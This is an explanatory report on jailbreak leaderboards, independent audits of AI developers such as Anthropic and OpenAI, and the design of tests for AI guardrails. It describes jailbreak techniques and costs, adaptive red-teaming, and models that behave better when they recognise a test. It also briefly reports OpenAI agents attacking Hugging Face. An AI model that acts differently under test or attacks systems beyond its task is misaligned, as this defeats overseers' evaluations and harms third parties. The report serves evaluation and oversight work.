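However, the price of an attack also depends on things unrelated to safeguards, such as what the developer charges. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) lists a million output tokens (short pieces of text) at $0.87 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If both models resisted attacks equally well and wrote equally long replies, Claude would seem almost 29 times as expensive to break, based on output alone. Prices in this market tend to fall, and a developer that halved its prices would appear to have weakened its safeguards.

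The estimate also leaves out the attacker's labour and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, measures effort in time instead. Breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Developers have concentrated on the worst dangers, so a high price in FAR.AI's five areas is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with fraud or harassment.

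A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues used only static attacks. They left out adaptive attacks, although they consider them particularly effective against the best-defended models, because running them against every request would have cost too much. The $14,200 is therefore the cost of one method of attack, and a skilled attacker may know a cheaper one. The team also did not check whether the models' dangerous instructions would have worked, so the weaker models may look more dangerous than they are.

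### Patches and newer models

A developer can change its safeguards at any time. According to F5 Labs, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June after Amazon researchers got it to write code for exploiting software flaws and the US government restricted foreigners' access. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained filter that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its result applies to the version with the retrained filter.

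All four developers have since released newer models, and a buyer in December cannot assume that July's results apply to them. Timm and colleagues found that even between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, universal jailbreaks disappeared in biology but stayed as common or became more common in the other areas.

In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose files the public can download. The model gave harmful help in 0.3% of cases when asked directly, and in up to 99.4% when the researchers used a single reusable bypass. Moonshot can improve the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

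### Harmless requests

FAR.AI did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first on its leaderboard. When the team sent the 360 requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model began to answer. That is good protection if the filter lets toxicologists and security staff do their work, but the test does not show whether it does.

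This was the main point in dispute in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the argument that the prompts behind the suspension were ordinary defensive requests, and that a model that refused them would be worse at fixing bugs.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December that counts both kinds of error. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), a model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. The index is meant to help customers choose a model. It covers many more models than FAR.AI's, but Artificial Analysis drew up the list of risks behind it with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models. It also chose the first harms to test partly on the advice of industry partners.

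### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a pass mark along with its ranking. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help in the five areas. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to meet this standard.

Timm and colleagues say that passing does not make a model secure, because the standard omits some kinds of jailbreak and harm, and every danger other than deliberate misuse. Failing is more informative, because it means the model is vulnerable to attacks that rival models already withstand with defences their developers have described publicly. Buyers can therefore use the standard to rule models out, which is also the best use of antivirus scores.

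Some developers already meet the standard, so the others cannot complain that it is impossible. But this also means the pass mark depends on the industry's current practice. If every developer were weak against some attack, there would be no reason to include that attack in a standard built on existing defences. Timm and colleagues plan to make later versions harder.

Developers could also patch the particular attacks in the test. FAR.AI gave them its full results before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. That would be a problem for a test with a fixed set of attacks, but FAR.AI can draw new combinations for each round from the more than 100 million that the 67 techniques allow.

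### MLCommons and GovAI

The industry consortium MLCommons had started on a shared test earlier. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of a benchmark that tests a model on harmful questions, first asked plainly and then with a jailbreak. The "resilience gap" is the drop in the share of safe replies between the two. Of 39 text models, 35 got a lower grade under attack, and the average drop was about 20 percentage points.

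Buyers could not use these results to choose a model, because MLCommons withheld the names. Its caution was justified, because its automated grader passed 17.1% of the unsafe replies and failed 29.7% of the safe ones. At those rates, if a model's share of safe replies fell from 80% to 60%, the measured share would fall from about 60% to 49%, only about half the true drop. MLCommons planned a more accurate grader and a public leaderboard for version 1.0, scheduled for early 2026.

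The resilience gap is also a poor basis for choosing. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 55%, but it is much safer under attack.

Researchers writing for GovAI, a research organisation, want developers themselves to report comparable figures. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and report results for each type of biological risk, along with the false positive rate on harmless prompts. It also asks for separate results for each way a developer offers a model, because a vetted laboratory may get looser safeguards than the public. FAR.AI's single price per model hides these differences. The researchers also sketch a framework of "safeguard levels", which they regard as preliminary, to combine the evidence and match it to different kinds of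 attacker.

### F5's rankings

F5, which sells AI guardrails, also publishes a monthly ranking of models. In August, F5 Labs put Claude Fable 5 first with a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 last with 45.20, which broadly agrees with FAR.AI. F5 benefits when buyers think that models need extra protection, and it runs the ranking with its own testing product. However, scores in the high nineties are unlikely to alarm buyers.

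Rankings agree less about other models. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* score models against attacks that researchers have validated, while Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single messages with longer conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. They and F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* give very different impressions of GPT-5.4:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| F5 Labs | Score of 93.21, fourth safest |
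| 0DIN | 36% of attacks succeeded, the most vulnerable of 26 models |
| Cisco, single message | 2.74% of attacks succeeded |
| Cisco, longer conversation | 24.68% of attacks succeeded |

A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. Cisco found that attacks over longer conversations succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often when one Grok model's reasoning mode was on. Timm and colleagues ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, so a customer who picks a faster, cheaper setting may get weaker protection than the leaderboard indicates.

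### Whether anyone has responded

Rohin Shah, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, replied that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, since some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair criticism of the count of successful attacks, because Timm and colleagues weighted all requests equally and chose realistic ones over the most extreme. It is a weaker defence of the gap between Gemini, where 231 expert attacks succeeded, and two rivals, where none did.

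FAR.AI works with the companies it ranks. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it tests models before release for many frontier developers. Developers listen to its findings, but they dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems.

Some developers do make repairs. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI newsletter, the organization's 2025 tests prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google. One of those tests measured whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views. FAR.AI repeated it on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had got worse. In F5's later ranking, Grok 4.7 High came third with 93.31, a very large improvement on Grok 4.5. The bad publicity may have contributed,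 but F5 doesn't explain the improvement.

No buyer seems to have said publicly that it chose or dropped a model because of the leaderboard. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers has little reason to pay more for safeguards against biological weapons, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. A government does have a reason, and FAR.AI suggests making the Minimal Standard a condition of public contracts.

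## Audits of AI developers

FAR.AI could rank Grok and Claude because anyone with an account can send them messages. But users can't learn from those messages how a company trained its model, or what its AI agents do inside the company before release. To check those things, an independent person must examine the company's records and talk to its staff, as an auditor does. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside evaluators this kind of access, though the terms differ considerably.

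### What only an audit can check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the fullest proposal so far. In their definition, auditors use non-public information to do two things. They verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and they judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The claims below are invented, but developers make similar ones:

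| Developer's claim | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The model on sale refuses to help with weapons | The model itself |
| Training did not reward the model for deceiving its supervisors | Training data and records |
| Staff monitor every AI agent at work inside the company | Monitoring logs and a full list of agents |
| A fifth of the company's computing power goes to safety research | Computing records |
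| Managers delay a release when the safety team objects | Internal messages and interviews |

An outsider can test only the first claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the others matter. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before customers get it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in normal use. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator (one that works inside a developer), but the example supports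 the argument.

An auditor can also catch ordinary mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report using unpublished material. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to prove much. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release supported it. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

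### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to trust an audit:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
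| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

As with the evaluation levels in Common Criteria, a higher AAL means a more thorough check, not a better result. An auditor could conclude at AAL-2 that a company is unsafe.

The higher the level, the more access an auditor needs. That access can include the model's internal workings, the training process, how computing power is allocated, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want each finding to come with conditions, so that it lapses when the company changes something it depended on.

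To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

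Each higher level costs more because the auditor takes less on trust. If only some developers pay for audits, the careful ones are at a disadvantage, so Brundage and colleagues want wide participation. They also apply Akerlof's argument to AI developers: without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Audits would also let a government or company choosing a model rely on one shared assessment instead of trying to do its own.

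Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The claim that private auditors can do this work therefore deserves close scrutiny, though few people outside such organisations have tried to audit a frontier developer.

### METR at Anthropic

The terms of METR's reviews have improved quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on the gpt-oss model, OpenAI set guidelines for the review's scope, and METR needed its approval to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Apart from any redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

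On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team that assesses risks and publishes the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

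The consulting firm Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic admits that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but says neither source exists yet.

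### METR's assessment of research speed

The clearest evidence of what access can achieve comes from an assessment that METR began before the October announcement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

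METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".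 METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement may have been literally true, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected of future models, so it is unclear whether the review influenced the decision. Testing a finished model could not have raised the question of whether the company had met this threshold.

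### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment lists the missing material in general terms, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

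METR's estimate from Anthropic's test scores is 1.9 times the old rate, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A reader who finds 1.4 more convincing cannot examine the redacted measures to see whether they support the higher figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the report still led many readers to expect AI to begin improving itself sooner.

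Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help its rivals do the same. But those details would also show how great the danger is, so this conflict will recur in every audit of research speed. Readers at least know that material was removed, which they would not if METR had agreed to keep quiet about the redactions.

METR was also going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic cancelled this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A developer with that power can prevent findings by ending an inquiry early, without having to redact them.

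### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
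| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later the monitoring of its models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit lab, get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, starting in early December. Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access, but it can ask for more and will report what OpenAI refuses. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions.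 Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. A main reason for giving evaluators access is that the public cannot test internal models, but Transluce can report what it learns about them only in confidence. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

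According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what its staff learn in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

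Critics told NPR that this falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which would probably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate to get in touch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

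Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Its work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an audit.

### Illinois and the White House

So far, developers have let evaluators in voluntarily. But an Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind.

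The White House has set an earlier deadline, but the commitment is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements an accord that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so a company could agree the scope of its first audit before those standards are set.

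The commitment may also be easy to meet. Anthropic describes it as a commitment to work with "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting it, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If they do meet it, a six-week pilot on a few models may satisfy the commitment as well as a full audit of a company's practices would.

### Who sets the criteria and chooses the auditor

An auditor can judge a developer against its own safety policy, the law, or the industry's best practice, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to use all three. The developer's own policy is the easiest to manipulate, because a developer that promises to monitor its agents "where appropriate" will pass more easily than one that promises to monitor all of them. Vendors could once narrow a Common Criteria evaluation in the same way. An annual audit against a company's own policy would give developers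 a reason to make vague promises, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the policy must contain.

In the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer also chose the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a lenient auditor would risk its whole business as well as its reputation. Developers would still choose their auditors, however, and the nonprofit would need to repeat some of the auditors' work to detect leniency.

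Britain has started by trying to make AI assurance a recognised profession. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which covers AI assurance in general, not just frontier developers. As steps towards a profession, the department planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assurer needs. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. A code and a register could help customers avoid unqualified assurers, but they would not give assurers access to developers, and a well-qualified assurer would still have to please whoever pays.

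A more ambitious idea is to license private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private bodies. These bodies would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver those outcomes. The American nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar scheme of "independent verification organisations". The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits.

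Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to take part. It would also make a wrong certificate more harmful, since people harmed by the certified system could lose their claim for damages. Licensing works only if the government can tell when a verifier is failing. That is hard when disasters are rare, because even a lax verifier may go years without one.

### Capture, expertise and standards

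*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues bluntly that METR is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many friends at the company. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research speed had discussed a job with the company and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

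METR's conduct partly answers the concern about capture. It took no money, disclosed these ties, and published a finding that suggested Anthropic's August report was too reassuring, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Bank supervisors do not have that worry, so the comparison with them will hold only when a law guarantees evaluators access.

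The shortage of people is easier to measure. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If six companies hire auditors by the end of December, they will compete for a small number of specialists or turn to general consultants. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and subcontract what they cannot do themselves, which would spread existing experts more widely but not create new ones.

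Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is anything to audit yet. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that took generations to develop. Auditors without such rules may fall back on what is easy to check, such as whether a signed policy exists. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

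Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them false. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This gives evaluators something definite to investigate without waiting for an agreed standard, though for now they must still judge how much evidence is enough. Cotra argues that other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better standards, so heavy redaction delays the rules that would make later audits more reliable.

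Developers cannot publish everything an auditor sees, because some of it could help criminals and some is worth a great deal to competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce extends only to the board committee, not to a regulator. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redactions protected secrets or only spared the company embarrassment.

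## Designing an informative test for an AI safety tool

Standards for auditing AI developers may take years to settle, but a company buying an AI guardrail can decide what the product must do and test whether it does. In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up orders, and can refund up to $200 without approval. The shop handles 20,000 conversations a day and is choosing between two guardrails.

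### What to measure

The shop first needs a definition of harm that leaves little room for opinion. It can count a harm whenever the agent issues a refund that the shop's written policy forbids. The tester runs the agent on a copy of the payment system and checks which refunds the copy recorded. Checking payment records avoids the errors that FAR.AI's automated graders made when judging text. But this definition leaves out other harms, such as revealing a customer's address, which need separate tests.

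The tester should also run every attack with the guardrail switched off, because the model behind the agent will refuse many attacks on its own. Suppose 60 of 300 attacks produce a forbidden refund without the guardrail, and 6 of those 60 still produce one with it on. The guardrail stopped 54 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 90%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of attacks failed, but that figure includes the 240 that would have failed without the guardrail.

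How hard the tester should try depends on what an attacker could gain. A single $200 refund would not justify much work, but an attack that works once may work again from other accounts. An attacker who could use 50 accounts to collect $10,000 overnight, before staff check the day's refunds, could profitably spend $5,000 finding the attack. The shop therefore plans for both a customer who copies 100 tricks from the internet and a specialist who works for 40 hours at $125 an hour.

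To test the guardrail on harmless traffic, the shop takes 10,000 real conversations from the previous month and removes names and addresses. It wants the guardrail to interrupt fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or about 20 a day. The shop can be 95% confident of this if the guardrail interrupts at most four of the 10,000. To help tell the products apart, the shop also uses a smaller set of difficult but harmless messages, such as angry demands for money and forwarded emails. SecureIQLab also plans to include order and invoice numbers that a crude filter could mistake for passwords. The shop reports results for the difficult messages separately from those for the ordinary conversations.

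The guardrail also slows every reply, so the shop limits the added delay to half a second for 99% of replies, measured during its busiest hour. A limit on the average could hide long delays. A product that adds 0.1 seconds to nine replies in ten and five seconds to the tenth averages only 0.59 seconds, but one customer in ten may give up. If the guardrail does not answer within two seconds, the agent must pass the refund to a human. The tester checks this by cutting the connection to the guardrail, and counts any refund that goes through unchecked as a failure.

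### How many attacks are enough

If a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test and the trials are independent, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such attacks would succeed. This is because, if a share p of attacks succeeds, the chance that none of 300 succeeds is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

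A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Attacks tried, none successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The shop can also limit the attempts. If it suspends an account after five blocked messages and the attacker has ten accounts, the attacker gets only 50 attempts, and the 63% falls to 39%. This may cost less than buying a better guardrail.

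Ranking two good products takes more trials than ruling out a bad one. If one guardrail stops 475 of 500 attacks (95%) and another stops 485 of a separate 500 (97%), the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 2.4 points, so the products may be equally good. The tester would need about 1,500 attacks per product for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Timm and colleagues print a range beside each count of successful attacks, which makes it harder for readers to mistake such a gap for proof that one product is better.

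The tester can learn more from 500 attacks by sending the same ones to both products. Suppose one product misses 15 attacks and the other misses those same 15 plus ten more. The products then differ on ten attacks, all in the first one's favour, and two equally good products would produce so one-sided a result only about 0.2% of the time. But if the two products miss entirely different attacks, the split is 25 to 15, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so a lab that publishes only the totals hides the difference.

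### Why related attacks are not independent trials

These calculations fail when the attacks resemble one another. Suppose the tester's 300 attacks consist of ten tricks, each in 30 wordings. A guardrail that recognises the trick of posing as the shop's manager will probably block most wordings of it. If all the versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only ten trials, and a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 26% instead of 1%.

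Most cases lie in between. A standard estimate of the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of attacks, m is the number of versions of each trick, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 300 attacks are worth about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 14%. If no attack succeeds, the tester cannot estimate r from the results, so the safest course is to use many different tricks with few versions of each.

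Repeating an attack has the same limitation. SecureIQLab plans to run every test case several times, which is sensible because a model may answer the same message differently each time, but ten runs of one attack do not count as ten different attacks.

The 63% is also only a guide to a real attacker's chance of success. An attacker who keeps rewording a trick that the guardrail recognises has a lower chance, and one who learns from each refusal may have a higher one. Skill also matters. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, the expert's attacks worked far more often than random ones. A failure rate therefore depends on who supplied the attacks as well as on the product.

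### Concealed attacks and an adaptive round

Before testing starts, the shop or the lab it hires should publish the method, including the definition of harm, the number of attacks, the mix of techniques and the scoring. Vendors can then object before they know who benefits. The tester keeps the attacks secret so that vendors cannot prepare for them. The tester can also publish a hash of the attack file in advance, so that anyone who later receives the file can check that nobody altered it.

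If the attacks are kept secret, outsiders cannot judge how good they are. The tester can release one in ten after the test and never use those again. Testing also exposes the attacks to the vendor if the guardrail runs in the vendor's cloud, where the vendor can store them and train on them. A retest therefore needs new attacks, which roughly doubles the work of writing them.

The fixed attacks represent the customer who copies tricks. To represent the specialist, the shop needs an adaptive round, in which testers see every refusal and revise their attacks. Adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences that researchers tried them on. Three testers each spend 40 hours on each product, and the shop records how long each one takes to get a forbidden refund. One might take 6 hours and another 19, while the third might not get one within the 40 hours.

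This round takes 240 hours and costs $30,000 for two products. Three testers are too few for a reliable rate. What they learn on the first product will also make them better at attacking the second, so they should not all start with the same one.

A tester may also get a refund by luck. Timm and colleagues guarded against this by trying each promising attack on 24 requests they had not used in the first screening. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 19% chance of succeeding on at least four of the first eight requests, but only a 3% chance of succeeding on at least half of the 24 new ones. The shop can do the same with new accounts and orders.

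### Settings and purchase

Many customers never change a product's default settings, so the tester should run the first round with those. But default settings cannot reflect the shop's own refund policy, so an ordinary engineer should then spend one day setting up each product from its public manual before the tester runs a second round. Publishing both results is fair to products that need configuring, but the second round nearly doubles the work.

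The tester should buy the product through an ordinary account, without naming the lab or the test. This makes it harder for a vendor to supply a special version, as three labs accused Qihoo 360 of doing. Such a test is hard to arrange because some vendors sell only after a sales call, and some licences forbid comparisons. A new account that sends hundreds of attacks in its first week also looks like a test, and the vendor could make the filter stricter for that account alone. An existing customer can avoid some of these problems by mixing the attacks into its own traffic.

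A tester who buys a product anonymously can't ask the vendor to check the settings, and a wrong setting can badly distort the result, as the test of CrowdStrike's Falcon showed. The tester can record the results first, then invite the vendor to inspect the configuration and explain any mistake. If a correction changes the score, the report should give both scores.

### Named failures and expiry dates

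The report should name every product tested, including those that failed, even though vendors may threaten to sue and some will refuse to cooperate next time. Detailed descriptions of failures also help attackers. SecureIQLab plans to tell vendors privately about any unknown flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing. Timm and colleagues named the models that failed but removed operational details from the public report. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers can ask for the full version. The shop could similarly publish the type of attack that worked and withhold its wording.

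A test result should expire when the vendor changes the filter or the shop changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. Even with the same filter, a new model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one did not. This rule is hard to apply strictly, because a vendor that updates its filter every week would never have a valid result.

A practical compromise is to run 300 new automated attacks after each change and repeat the full test after a major change or after six months. The short test will catch a serious fault but can miss a small decline. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the guardrail has a 22% chance of stopping all 300 attacks.

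### Test material in training data

Because AI safety tools learn from examples, test material can enter their training data, as it could with GuardBench's public datasets. A vendor may also collect attacks from earlier test reports or its customers' traffic, which may include the tester's.

Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate publicly, so they mostly wrote new versions that kept each technique's underlying idea. A tester can also measure the effect of such patching by comparing old attacks with new ones of the same types. If a guardrail stops 98% of 500 old attacks and 90% of 500 new ones, the eight-point gap has a margin of error of about three points, so chance cannot explain it. The new attacks may be harder, but the tester can check this by running both sets on a filter whose training ended before anyone published the old ones.

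Putting a unique random string in every test file also helps, because developers can search their training data for the string and remove the file. But a developer who wants a high score can ignore the string, so testers still need new attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

The second problem is that the model behind the agent may refuse a fraudulent refund because the request looks like a test. The shop will then overestimate its protection.

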